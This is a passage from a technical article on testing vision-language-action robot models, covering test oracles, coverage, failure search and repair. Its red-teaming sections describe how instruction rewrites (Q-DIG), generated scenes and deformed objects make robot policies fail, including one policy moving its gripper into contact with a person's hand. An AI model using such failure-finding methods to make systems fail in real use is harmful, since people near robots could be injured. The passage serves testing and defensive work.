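Adding an object caused the most violations, with the highest rate in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task at the loose threshold. The set-up may explain some of this, because the study placed the "non-interfering" object 0.1 m from the target, close enough that a robot arm might reasonably approach from another side to avoid the object.

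Two experts watched paired videos of 192 failures, half from each type of oracle, and described what had gone wrong. The resulting taxonomy divides failures into manipulation, motion, and planning and reasoning. Failures that only the symbolic oracle found were mostly in planning and reasoning, such as unfinished tasks and actions in the wrong order. The relations exposed more motion and manipulation problems, including roundabout paths, unstable control and collisions.

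This is good evidence that relations can find real faults that final-state checks miss, but it does not show how many of the 3,527 violations at the strict threshold were real faults. The researchers chose the sample partly for variety, so its proportions can't be used to estimate the rate across all violations, and they describe violations only as "potential faults".

### Thresholds and repeated runs

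The researchers set the three thresholds at about the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances in a preliminary analysis. About 80% of any set of distances exceed its 20th percentile, however well or badly the robots behave. In the main study, the relations flagged 77%, 48% and 25% of the follow-ups, close to the 80%, 50% and 20% that these percentiles would suggest. The match need not be exact, partly because the negation relation treats a short distance as the violation. But the number of violations mostly reflects the choice of threshold and is weak evidence of how many faults the models have.

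A violation of the relations at the strict threshold is very weak evidence that the task failed. The symbolic oracle failed 4,295 follow-ups and passed 5,025. At the strict threshold, the relations flagged 85% of the failed runs but also 70% of the passed ones. At the loose threshold, they flagged 33% and 18%. Overall, 46% of follow-ups failed the symbolic check, compared with 51% of those with a strict violation and 62% of those with a loose one. A strict violation may still indicate a problem with motion quality, but someone has to watch the video to find out.

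The study also lacks a control in which nothing changes between the two runs. Its 219,168 seconds of computing time equal exactly one run of each source and follow-up test, which leaves no time for repeats. The control matters because models that start from random noise can take different paths in identical tests. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) point out in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* that GR00T N1.7 can grasp an object in one run and miss it in the next, with the same scene and instruction. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that this kind of noise changed GR00T-N1.5's mean success rates by 2–3% between repeats in fixed scenes. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) reports that when the same trained models were tested twice at 120 object placements on a low-cost physical arm,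 the outcome changed at 40.

Repeated runs of OpenVLA would probably be identical. When Valle and colleagues gave models the same input several times, the outputs matched exactly in six of twelve combinations of model and task, including all four with OpenVLA. Jiang and colleagues found that repeated runs on one machine were bit-for-bit identical, but a different processor or graphics card could change the path and sometimes the outcome. A deviation of 0.15 m may therefore be a real effect of the changed wording in one model and normal variation between runs in another, and a single threshold for all five models can't distinguish the two.

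The mug arm's tester could measure the scatter directly by running the unchanged test ten times, which gives 45 pairs of paths. If 95% of those pairs are less than 0.14 m apart, then 0.14 m is a defensible tolerance for the first three relations, with a false-alarm rate of roughly 5%. A deviation of 0.12 m after a synonym is substituted would then be no reason for concern. The tester should publish the scatter too, because an erratic arm gets a wider tolerance and so passes more easily. The tester should also check that nothing in the test changed between runs. *Faster and Better?* found that in the RoboTwin benchmark, the same seed can produce the same scene with a different instruction.

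### Measuring quality and uncertainty

A pass-or-fail verdict also leaves out large differences in how well the robot did the task. The engineers who reviewed the 908 genuine successes graded each as high, medium or low quality. A high-quality run went directly to the object and didn't drop it, while a low-quality run might include repeated collisions or failed grasps. They graded 404 runs high, 197 medium and 307 (a third) low. π0 picked up the object 161 times and SpatialVLA 191 times, but only 51 of π0's runs were high quality, compared with 132 of SpatialVLA's. The engineers agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.85), and a third expert settled their disagreements.

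Grading by hand took sessions spread over 15 days, so Valle and colleagues tested whether 13 automatic metrics could stand in for it. Eight measure uncertainty:

- Four use the probabilities that the model assigns to its action tokens: the highest probability, the margin between the top two, and two measures of how widely the probability is spread (entropy and DeepGini).
- Three measure how abruptly the commands change from step to step, using first, second and third differences.
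- One measures how much the commands vary when the model receives the same input several times.

The five quality metrics use the gripper's actual path. Three are again first, second and third differences, one is the average jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), and one tracks whether the gripper keeps getting closer to its goal. The second difference at step *t* is *p*ₜ − 2*p*ₜ₋₁ + *p*ₜ₋₂, where *p* is the gripper's position. It stays at zero for a gripper moving steadily through 0, 1, 2 and 3 cm, but is −3 and then 3 for one that briefly moves backward, through 0, 2, 1 and 3 cm.

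The table gives rank correlations between three of the metrics and the engineers' grades. A value of 1 would mean that steadier or more confident runs always received better grades, and 0 would mean no relation. The table omits OpenVLA because that model had too few successes on two of the tasks.

| Task | Path, second difference: π0 | SpatialVLA | Commands, second difference: π0 | SpatialVLA | Highest token probability: π0 | SpatialVLA |
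|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Move near | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Put in | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| Put on | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.41 | −0.66 | 0.33 |

The second difference of the path is the most consistent of the three, and the researchers recommend it. Token probabilities are much less dependable for π0. When it stacked objects, its more confident runs tended to get worse grades. Because π0 generates continuous movements, the researchers had to take token probabilities from an earlier stage of the network. Those probabilities may have little to do with the final movement.

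Smoothness is also a poor guide to whether the task succeeded. Some failed runs scored very well because the robot had not moved at all. The progress metric separated successes from failures best, but it needs the position of the goal and largely repeats what the symbolic oracle checks. None of the metrics adequately captured the final orientation of the object, which the researchers note could matter for an open bottle of water. It would matter just as much for a mug of coffee. For the mug arm, these scores are most useful for choosing which successful runs a person should watch. (Using them as live alarms is a matter for runtime monitoring.)

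### Vision-language models as judges

Another option is to show the video to a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in text, and ask whether the robot succeeded. This doesn't require access to a simulator's internal state, so it could in principle work in a real café. *VISOR* (Saurabh, Valle and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1,032 of the simulated videos from the quality study, half of them successes and half failures. The table shows the percentage of successes and the percentage of failures that each model classified as successful. The percentages for failures are derived from the published precision and recall.

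| Task | GPT-4.1: successes passed | GPT-4.1: failures passed | Gemini: successes passed | Gemini: failures passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move near | 25% | 5% | 73% | 57% |
| Pick up | 54% | 16% | 84% | 54% |
| Put in | 74% | 2% | 65% | 18% |
| Put on | 75% | 3% | 87% | 42% |

GPT-4.1 was strict and Gemini lenient. Typical errors were passing a run that was almost complete, or one in which the robot put a Coca-Cola can in the basket instead of a Pepsi can. Both judges did worse at grading quality, where the best result was 48% correct. They often overlooked slight collisions and unstable grasps, and their stated confidence stayed close to 100% even when they were wrong. Both models date from 2025. Current ones may well do better, but a tester would have to measure that.

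Even a fairly accurate judge can distort a success rate. Suppose the mug arm succeeds in 900 of 1,000 episodes and the judge has GPT-4.1's error rates for "put on". It would pass about 671 of the successes and 3 of the failures, for an apparent success rate of 67%. Around 70% of its "failure" verdicts would be wrong. A tester who knows the judge's error rates can recover the true rate as (0.675 − 0.032) / (0.746 − 0.032) ≈ 0.90. This works only if the error rates also hold for the café's own videos, so a person needs to label a sample of those to check. The judge costs about $0.03 and takes about seven seconds per video, which leaves time for this labelling.

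### Generated step-by-step oracles

Language models can also write the oracle before the test instead of judging the video afterwards. MANGO breaks an instruction into small steps and attaches a symbolic check to each. For "store the bottle of water in the fridge", the result is

(Open(fridge) ∥ Pick(bottle)) ≺ Place(bottle, fridge) ≺ Close(fridge),

where ∥ means "in either order" and ≺ means "before". For the mug arm, each mug would have Pick ≺ Place, and the arm could take the mugs in any order. One model drafts the checks, several others look for particular kinds of error, and another accepts the draft or sends it back.

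Valle and colleagues found that 79% of the oracles generated for ten LIBERO tasks ran, as did 93% of those for 24 tasks with a simulated humanoid. Those that ran agreed with the benchmarks' own oracles in 91% of 2,814 episodes (98% on LIBERO and 87% with the humanoid). The generated oracles also identified the first failed step correctly in 78% of the 336 failures that the researchers checked by hand. That figure was 50% before the researchers corrected two simulator functions that the oracles called. One of them measured an object's height from the ground, so some objects resting on a table counted as "lifted".

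A generated oracle can be correct even when it disagrees with the benchmark's oracle. When the cabinet door pushed the bottle inside, the generated oracle correctly returned a fail, but the comparison counted this as an error. In another task, the object sometimes bounced out of its container after the robot had placed it there. The generated oracle had already marked the step as complete, so it returned a pass. The paper defends this result on the grounds that the bounce was a flaw in the simulated physics. In a café, a mug that bounces off the tray has not been cleared, whatever the cause, so the oracle should check the final state again after the last step. The tester would still have to write the rule about the water glass separately, since "clear the mugs" doesn't mention it.

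## Test coverage and the search for failures

Even a perfect oracle can judge only the episodes that a tester runs, and no tester can run every possible episode. Suppose the mug arm's tester divides the table into 100 squares and wants to try six kinds of mug, eight handle directions, ten levels of light and 20 wordings of the request. That makes 960,000 combinations with only one mug on the table. A simulated run in VLATest took 19.8 seconds on average, so running every combination once would take 220 days. The tester therefore has to choose which combinations to run, either spreading the tests out to leave few gaps or concentrating them where the arm seems likely to fail.

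### What coverage measures

Test coverage is the share of a defined space of situations that a test suite has exercised. More tests don't always increase coverage. If a mug can be placed in any of 100 squares, 200 episodes with the mug in the same square cover only 1% of the squares. Coverage also differs from the failure rate, since testing an arm in every square gives 100% coverage whether the arm succeeds or fails. According to *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022), testers use coverage to select inputs from a large space, generate new tests and judge how complete a test set is.

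A coverage figure depends on how the tester defines the space. If the space consists only of squares on a table, a test suite that never changes the lighting can still reach 100%.

### Coverage of code and neurons

Line coverage is almost useless for judging how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. In *DeepXplore* (2017), ten randomly chosen inputs ran every line of code in each of 15 networks, so the paper proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, which is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold *t* for at least one test input. With *t* = 0.75, the same ten inputs activated at most 33.1% of the neurons in any network, and at most 1.5% in the three largest image classifiers. The rationale was that neurons respond to different features, so a neuron that no test activates suggests an untested feature. In a small digit classifier, two images of the same digit shared 74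 active neurons on average, compared with 46 for two images of different digits.

Later studies cast doubt on whether tests with higher neuron coverage find more errors. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) describes an experiment in which 25 random images brought a digit classifier close to 100% neuron coverage but missed many of its errors. In DeepXplore's measurements, 10,000 images of digits reached only 58% to 84%, so coverage depends heavily on the network and the threshold. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) confirmed that using a network's gradients to construct misleading inputs uncovers defects more effectively than maximising coverage.

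The most relevant evidence for VLA models comes from language models, which are also transformers. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) found that inputs causing errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with added noise. Coverage tracked the diversity of the inputs in 26 of 33 configurations, but they call it "largely a placebo" for revealing errors. The amount of computation required is another obstacle. Wang and colleagues decided against neuron coverage in VLATest because VLA models can have billions of parameters. Criteria that compare neurons in pairs require even more computation, since a layer of 4,096 neurons has 8.4 million pairs.

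### Trajectory coverage in VLATest

Wang and colleagues instead used trajectory coverage, which they adapted from the testing of self-driving cars. They divide the desk into cells and calculate the share in which the suite has placed the target object. The last column of the table gives the expected coverage if the desk has 100 equal cells and the object is placed in one at random for each scene, which is 1 − 0.99ⁿ for *n* scenes.

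| Scenes | Pick up | Move near | Put on | Put in | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The match is so close that the measured coverage adds almost no information beyond the number of scenes. Coverage is also the same for all four tasks, although the models did far better at picking up objects than at the other three.

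Wang and colleagues concluded from the full coverage at 1,000 scenes that their scenes "are sufficient", but their own later experiments contradict this. All 1,000 scenes per task used the default lighting and camera position, and many previously successful runs failed when the team changed either one. Trajectory coverage could not have revealed either weakness, because the target objects stood in the same places as before.

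Trajectory coverage also misses gaps that involve only the objects. VLATest drew on 18 kinds of object, which gives 1,800 combinations of object and cell. A thousand random scenes would cover only about 43% of them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that trajectory coverage may not be the best measure, but defend it as pragmatic because robot manipulation has no established one. This is a fair reason to report the number, but it doesn't justify calling the test suite sufficient.

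### Pairwise testing

In pairwise testing, the tester lists the factors that vary and chooses a few values for each. The tester then looks for a small set of tests in which every value of each factor appears at least once with every value of every other factor.

Suppose the café's staff use three verbs ("put", "move" and "take"), five objects and five destinations, which makes 3 × 5 × 5 = 75 possible instructions. The grid below covers every verb-object, verb-destination and object-destination pair with 25 of them. Each cell is one test, and the word in it is the verb.

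| | Tray | Sink | Shelf | Trolley | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | put | move | take | put | move |
| Glass | move | take | put | move | put |
| Espresso cup | take | put | move | put | move |
| Travel flask | put | move | put | move | take |
| Teapot | move | put | move | take | put |

The grid has a cell for each pair of object and destination, so every object is tested with every destination. Every verb appears in each row and each column, so it is tested with every object and every destination. No smaller suite would work, because there are 25 object-destination pairs and each test covers only one.

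The savings grow quickly with more factors. Six factors with five values each have 15,625 combinations, but 25 well-chosen tests can cover every pair. A suite that included lighting and camera position as factors would have to combine them with different objects and table areas. VLATest's 1,000 default scenes did not do this.

Pairwise testing can miss failures that occur only when three particular values are combined. If the arm fails only when someone asks it to "take" the teapot to the sink, the grid above misses the failure because it combines the teapot and the sink only with "put". The grid contains a third of the 75 instructions, so if only one instruction causes a failure, there is a one-in-three chance that the grid includes it. The tester also has to divide continuous quantities such as position into a few values.

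### Adaptive random testing

Adaptive random testing spreads tests out without a grid. It relies on the observation that failures tend to cluster, so a scene very similar to one that passed will probably pass too. To choose the next scene, the tester's program does the following:

1. It generates a set *C* of random candidate scenes and describes each as a list of numbers, such as the mug's position and rotation.
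2. For each candidate *c*, it calculates the distance to every scene in *S*, the set of scenes already run, and keeps the smallest.
3. It runs the candidate for which this smallest distance is largest, *s*\* = argmax over *c* in *C* of [ min over *s* in *S* of dist(*c*, *s*) ].

Suppose the tester has already tried a mug at (10, 10) and (40, 30), measured in centimetres from a corner of the table. The program proposes (12, 14), (25, 20) and (40, 10). These are 4.5, 18.0 and 20.0 cm from the nearest position already tried, so the program runs the farthest, (40, 10). When a scene has several features, the choice also depends on their units. With position in metres and rotation in degrees, rotation would outweigh everything else unless the tester rescaled the numbers.

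### FATE-VLA: learning where the model fails

Adaptive random testing ignores the results of earlier tests. *FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) adds a surrogate model, a small classifier that predicts from the object's type, position and orientation whether the VLA model will fail. A prediction takes almost no time compared with a simulated episode. The search starts with adaptive random testing, trains the surrogate once there has been at least one success and one failure, and retrains it after every subsequent episode.

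The search comes in two main variants. The sorting variant ranks random candidates from most to least distant and runs the first that the surrogate expects to fail. If it expects none to fail, the most distant candidate runs. The weighted variant draws some of its candidates from the neighbourhood of earlier failures and gives each a score:

score(*c*) = *α* · *p*(*c*) + (1 − *α*) · *d*(*c*), with *α* = min(0.85, *i*/*N*).

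Here *p* is the predicted probability of failure, *d* is the distance to the nearest earlier scene, rescaled to between 0 and 1, *i* is the number of the current test and *N* is the total number of tests. The search therefore favours scenes unlike earlier ones at first and likely failures later. Suppose candidate A has *p* = 0.9 and *d* = 0.2, and candidate B has *p* = 0.4 and *d* = 0.8. At test 60 of 200, *α* is 0.3, A scores 0.41 and B scores 0.68, so B runs. At test 160, *α* is 0.8, A scores 0.76 and B scores 0.48, so A runs.

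Kanwal and colleagues tested four VLA models in the SimplerEnv simulator on one task, picking up an object. They chose this task because models had done best at it in earlier studies, which makes failures harder to find. Each scene had one of seven objects in an area of 45 by 40 cm. The baselines were purely random scenes and adaptive random testing without a surrogate. They ran each search ten times, with 200 scenes per run. The table gives median failure rates for the baselines and for the two variants with a random forest, a surrogate that averages 150 decision trees.

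| Model | Random | Adaptive random | Sorting | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 38.0% | 60.0% | 59.6% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6% | 36.5% | 65.3% | 62.8% |
| π0 | 54.0% | 55.5% | 68.8% | 73.7% |
| OpenVLA-7b | 95.3% | 95.7% | 97.0% | 97.5% |

Nearly all of the gain came from the surrogate, while spreading the scenes out added at most 1.5 percentage points. The failures of the three stronger models must therefore follow patterns that a simple classifier can learn from a few dozen episodes. OpenVLA failed so often that searching for failures could add little.

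The study also measured variety, because a search that keeps finding the same failure is not very useful. For GR00T-N1.6, trajectory coverage stayed at about 86% with either variant. This doesn't show that the tests were evenly spread, because a cell counts once however many scenes fall in it, and a search can reach most cells while running half its tests in one small region. The share of cells in which the model failed rose only from 78.2% with random scenes to 83.0% with the sorting variant, although the number of failures rose from about 71 to 131. Most of the extra failures were probably repeats in regions where random testing also finds failures. The sorting variant also concentrated on fewer objects, exposing failures with 84.8% of the objects, compared with 95.7% for random scenes. The weighted variant reached 97.1%, so it is better for a tester who wants a broad list of faults.

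### From failures found to failures in use

The summary of *FATE-VLA* reports that GR00T-N1.6's success rate "dropped from 64.4% to 34.7%". The same unchanged model succeeded in 64.4% of random scenes and in 34.7% of the scenes that the sorting variant chose because failure looked likely. The lower rate shows that the search works, but it doesn't predict how often a robot will succeed in use, where nobody arranges the objects to make it fail. The higher rate could predict that only if objects in use were spread evenly over the same 45 by 40 cm.

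Failure rates from a search are also a poor way to compare models, because the search adapts to each. EO-1 failed slightly more often than GR00T-N1.6 in random scenes (36.7% against 35.6%) but less often under the sorting search (60.0% against 65.3%).

Importance weighting can convert the results of a search into an estimate for actual use. Each tested scene *x* gets the weight *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), where *p* is how often the scene occurs under the operating conditions and *q* is how often the search chooses it. With *f* = 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, the estimate from *n* scenes is

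failure rate ≈ (1/*n*) · Σ *f*ᵢ · *p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ).

Suppose guests leave 10% of their mugs near the table's edge, where the arm fails 80% of the time, and the other 90% further in, where it fails 10% of the time. Its failure rate in use is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 17%. A search that puts half of its 200 scenes near the edge finds 80 failures there and 10 further in, so the failure rate appears to be 45%. To correct for this, each scene is weighted by its group's share in use divided by its share in the search, which gives 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for edge scenes and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for the rest. The weighted estimate is (80 × 0.2 + 10 × 1.8)/200 = 17%, the same as the rate in use.

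The calculation needs both *p* and *q*, which are hard to get in practice. To get *p*, the café's owner would have to record where guests leave their mugs. *q* is hard to get because FATE-VLA always runs the top-ranked candidate and does not record how likely each scene was to be chosen. A tester could estimate *q* by repeating the selection step thousands of times with fresh candidates, which takes little time because that step doesn't run the robot. Even then, a scene that the search almost never picks gets a very large weight. If guests used one spot 50 times as often as the search did, a single failure there would add 25 percentage points to an estimate based on 200 scenes. Scenes that the search can never choose contribute nothing to the estimate, however often the arm fails in them.

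A simple safeguard is to draw each scene from the operating conditions with a probability of, say, 20%, and otherwise take it from the search. No weight can then exceed 5. The tester could also estimate the failure rate from the random fifth alone and use the other scenes only to find faults.

### Predicting failures on real robots

FATE-VLA ran only in simulation, but the results of a similar search have been tested on a real arm. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for small changes to an object's shape that make a robot fail. (Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The program moves a few points on the object's surface, deforms the rest smoothly, runs the policy on the new shape in a simulator, and makes further variations of the shapes with the lowest success. On the real arm, success fell from 90%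 with the original object to as low as 22.5% with a shape found this way. The policies were specialised for grasping, insertion and opening drawers, and were not VLA models. For the mug arm, such a search might find a handle that the gripper can't hold, but the owner would still have to check whether any guest is likely to bring a mug like that.

Predictive red teaming tries to find harmful conditions without running the robot in them at all. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, start from ordinary camera images taken at the beginning of episodes. For the mug arm, the procedure would be as follows:

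1. An image editor changes each picture according to a written request, such as "add a person close to the table". It makes four versions, and a vision-language model picks the best or rejects them all.
2. The policy processes the edited image, and the program reads out the vector of numbers with which the policy represents it internally. It then measures how far this vector lies from those of the most similar ordinary images.
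3. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the program flags the image as an anomaly. The threshold is set so that the share of ordinary images flagged roughly equals the policy's known failure rate.
4. The predicted success rate under the new condition is 1 minus the share of edited images flagged.

Majumdar and colleagues checked the predictions in more than 500 trials on a real robot arm, using two diffusion policies that each succeeded about 65% of the time in ordinary conditions. They tried twelve changes to the lighting, the table's colour and height, and the objects and people nearby. Some effects were hard to guess. For one policy, changing the table's height cut success to about 10%, while a person standing close made almost no difference, and the method ranked these two changes correctly. Across the twelve changes, the rank correlation between predicted and actual success was 0.8 for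 one policy and 0.7 for the other, with average errors of 0.10 and 0.19 respectively.

The paper describes these errors as roughly within the noise of 20 trials per condition. Chance alone would produce an average error of about 0.09 at most, so that description is nearly true for the first policy but not for the second. A tester could reasonably use the method to decide which conditions to try first on the robot, but an error of 0.19 is too large for deciding whether to deploy a policy.

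The method can only detect changes that show up in the picture. A closed travel flask looks the same full or empty, but the full one is heavier and may slip. The method also uses only the first image of an episode, so it can't predict what happens once the arm moves.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) removed the second limit by training a video model to generate what the robot's four cameras would show after each movement. A VLA policy could then run for whole eight-second episodes in edited scenes. For their best policy, the model correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object would reduce success most, a new background less, and added clutter least. However, the predicted success rates were consistently too low.

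They also used the video model to look for dangerous behaviour. The team generated scenes, each paired with a request, and used a Gemini model to keep only those with a hazard, an ambiguity and a danger that depended on both the image and the request. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the policy moved the gripper into contact with a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it did so even though scissors were lying on the keyboard. The team rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot made the same mistakes. These examples don't show how often the policy fails. But the mug arm's owner worries about a hand in the gripper's path, and the team found that failure without risking an injury.

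Predictions of this kind can go out of date. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that an updated policy may reach situations outside the data used to calibrate the predictor, so even an unchanged predictor would need new checks against real outcomes.

### Test scenes written by language models

Building varied scenes by hand is slow, and language models can automate much of it. *LADEV* (2024) turns a written description of a scene into simulator settings for testing VLA models, choosing objects from a list and adjusting the light. *Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) uses a vision-language model to generate human behaviour that might lead the robot to violate a given requirement, then uses the simulation results to improve the next scenario. For the mug arm, the requirement could be "never touch a guest", and the model could generate guests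 who reach across the table when the arm might touch them.

These generators often produce scenes that look right but that a robot can't use. In *EmbodiedStudio*, Zhao and Yang (2026) gave 50 requests to six systems, all running the same language model. They scored whether a robot could do the task in the resulting scene, based on whether it had room to move, could reach the objects and could operate drawers and doors. The five existing systems scored between 4 and 69 out of 100. The lowest scorer still got 73 for physical stability, so a scene can be stable but useless as a test. Zhao and Yang's own system, which tries out each scene in simulation and has a separate reviewer inspect it, scored 98.

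Unusable scenes are a particular problem for a failure search. If a mug is out of the arm's reach, every policy fails, the surrogate model learns to predict failure in such scenes, and the search generates more of them. The tester can guard against this by checking that a motion planner or another policy can solve a scene before counting a failure there against the model under test.

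## Using test failures to make a robot more reliable before deployment

A search such as FATE-VLA leaves the tester with a list of failed episodes. Suppose the mug arm's list has 40 of them. Turning that list into a more reliable arm takes five steps:

1. Reproduce each failure by running the same scene ten more times with the unchanged model.
2. Group the failures that look alike. Perhaps the mug's handle pointed away from the arm in 25 of the 40.
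3. Diagnose the cause by changing one thing at a time, for example by turning the handle and leaving everything else in place.
4. Change the model, the instruction or the rules of use.
5. Retest the failed scenes, similar scenes that played no part in the repair, and everything that worked before.

A single retest can make a repair look successful when it did nothing. If the arm fails in a scene one time in five, it will pass a single retest 80% of the time even if nothing has changed. The tester should therefore run the old and new versions equally often in the same scenes and compare their failure rates.

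Software can help diagnose failures. _Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies_ (Agia, 2026) traces successes and failures to the training demonstrations that contributed most to them. It uses influence functions, which estimate how an outcome would change if one training example were given more or less weight. For _π*0.6_, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to predict how many steps a robot still needs to finish its task. In one laundry episode, the predicted number of steps rose when the left arm swung up and crumpled a folded shirt, so a tester could use such a network to find when an episode went wrong.

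### Repairs that need no retraining

The easiest change is to reword the instruction. In VLATest, the models often grasped the right object but almost never got it into its container, and Wang and colleagues suspected that they could not break a long instruction into steps. The researchers split "put A into B" into two prompts, "pick up A" and then "put A into B", and reran the same 1,000 scenes with all seven models. The share of runs in which the robot moved the right object rose from 0.6% to 6.2%, but the success rate fell from about 0.5% to 0.1%. Octo-small moved the right object in 17.4% of runs, up from 1.1%, while its success rate dropped from 1.1% to zero.

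Wang and colleagues still consider prompting promising, and they may be right, since a model has to move the object before it can place it. But a team that tracked only the intermediate step would have seen a tenfold improvement, even though the system completed fewer tasks than before.

Another option is to narrow the permitted tasks. Wang and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect a VLA model to handle every possible situation, and ask for guidelines on where to use one. In the earlier example, guests leave 10% of their mugs near the table's edge, and the arm fails on 80% of those and 10% of the rest. Out of 100 mugs, it clears 83 and fails on 17. If the owner forbids it to touch mugs near the edge, it clears 81, fails on 9 and leaves 10 for the staff. The café gives up two cleared mugs and avoids eight failures, some of which would have been spills. Something other than the model has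 to enforce the limit, though, because a model that misjudges mugs near the edge may also misjudge where the edge is.

### Q-DIG: finding and training on difficult instructions

Retraining is more ambitious. Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation…*, built Q-DIG, a program that looks for instructions that make a VLA model fail and then uses them as training data. It relies on quality-diversity search, which keeps the best example of each of several kinds instead of a single overall winner. Q-DIG's archive has eight slots, one for each style of instruction, such as rare vocabulary, slang, needless adverbs or step-by-step directions. The search repeats four steps:

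1. The program picks an instruction from the archive, starting with the original one.
2. A vision-language model, which also receives a picture of the scene, rewrites the instruction in a chosen style. It produces five sets of ten, and the program keeps the most varied set.
3. The robot attempts the task several times with each new instruction in a simulator. If it succeeds in a share *p* of the attempts, the instruction scores *J* = *p*(1 − *p*).
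4. A language model decides which style the instruction really has. The instruction enters that slot if the slot is empty or if it scores higher than the current occupant.

The score is highest, at 0.25, when the robot succeeds half the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. Srikanth and colleagues chose this score because an instruction that always fails may no longer describe the task.

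For the repair, they divided the 50 existing demonstrations of each task among nine instructions, the original and eight from the search, so nobody had to record new movements. They held out two generated instructions per task for testing and ran each instruction 50 times on the ten tasks of LIBERO's Goal suite. The table gives the percentage of successful runs before and after this training. Its third row uses instructions from Embodied Red Teaming, an earlier program that also searches for failures but does not aim for particular styles.

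| Instructions tested | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | GR00T N1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4 → 93.8 | 96.8 → 96.4 | 77.0 → 64.8 |
| Unseen, from Q-DIG | 63.9 → 88.9 | 67.5 → 73.4 | 33.7 → 55.1 |
| Unseen, from Embodied Red Teaming | 66.2 → 66.9 | 62.3 → 70.8 | 18.1 → 37.6 |
| Unseen plain rephrasings | 90.3 → 84.7 | 90.7 → 95.7 | 28.2 → 47.7 |

The gain on unseen Q-DIG instructions persisted when Srikanth and colleagues repeated the OpenVLA-OFT experiment with five different splits of the instructions. Success averaged 87.1% across the splits.

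They also tried the repair on a real arm with the task "push the coke can". On two instructions left out of training, successes rose from 0 to 7 out of 10 for one and from 8 to 9 out of 10 for the other. The first gain is too large to be chance, but the second could easily be.

Q-DIG's instructions can be odd. Few café guests would say "meticulously exert force upon the aluminum beverage container", although 40 people in a user study ranked Q-DIG's instructions as more human-like than those of two other methods. A simpler option for the café is a button that always sends the original instruction. The unrepaired OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 97.4% of the time with that instruction, more often than the repaired model did with any wording. With the button, however, guests can no longer ask for things in their own words.

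### Training on the robot's own successes in difficult scenes

The same approach works for scenes. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Q-DEG, which keeps the instruction fixed and varies the objects' positions, the camera, the lighting and the colours. The model attempts each scene four times. If it succeeds at least once and fails at least once, Q-DEG saves the shortest successful attempt as a training example for the model.

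Zhao and colleagues kept 20% of the difficult scenes for testing. On these scenes, the success rate rose from 38.0% to 81.8% for π0.5 and from 47.2% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, but only from 54.8% to 56.1% for π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs tokens.

This method gives the model nothing to learn from when it always fails. Zhao and colleagues also sampled scenes evenly from the full range of possible settings, and in 3,200 attempts π0-FAST never both succeeded and failed in the same scene. In such cases, a person has to show the robot what to do.

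### Demonstrations and human corrections

For the mug arm, targeted collection would mean recording demonstrations of the 25 scenes with awkward handles rather than 25 more of mugs it already clears. But a skilled operator rarely tips a mug, so ordinary demonstrations contain few examples of how to recover from a tipped one. In a correction, the operator lets the policy run and takes over when it goes wrong, which produces data from the situations that the policy's own errors lead to.

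*EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) combines the two. If a model can't do a task at all, people record demonstrations until it succeeds about 40% of the time. The robot then practises, and an operator can override any part of an action chunk with a hand controller. The operator steps in often at first and eventually not at all.

Corrections also have limits. Amin and colleagues always treat them as good examples during training, but point out that operators don't always act optimally and that taking over mid-movement can be disruptive. Their shirt-folding model did worse when trained only on demonstrations and corrections than when it also learned from the robot's unaided attempts.

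### Reinforcement learning from the robot's own attempts

In reinforcement learning, a robot tries a task repeatedly, and training makes the actions that led to good outcomes more likely. Amin and colleagues call their version RECAP, and Physical Intelligence first posted it in November 2025. Every step costs the robot one point and a failed episode costs many more. A value network predicts *V*, the total reward still to come. The advantage of an action compares what happened over the next *N* steps with that prediction:

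advantage = (rewards over *N* steps) + *V*(after) − *V*(before).

Suppose the value function predicts that the mug arm will need 200 more steps, so *V* = −200. After 50 steps, the arm has a firm grip on a mug, and the value function predicts 120 more. The advantage is −50 − 120 + 200 = 30, which means the arm is 30 steps ahead of the original prediction. If the arm had tipped the mug and the new prediction were 260 more steps, the advantage would be −110.

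During training, the VLA model receives the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" with each action, depending on whether that action's advantage exceeds a threshold. After training, it always receives "Advantage: positive". The model can therefore learn from poor attempts without copying them.

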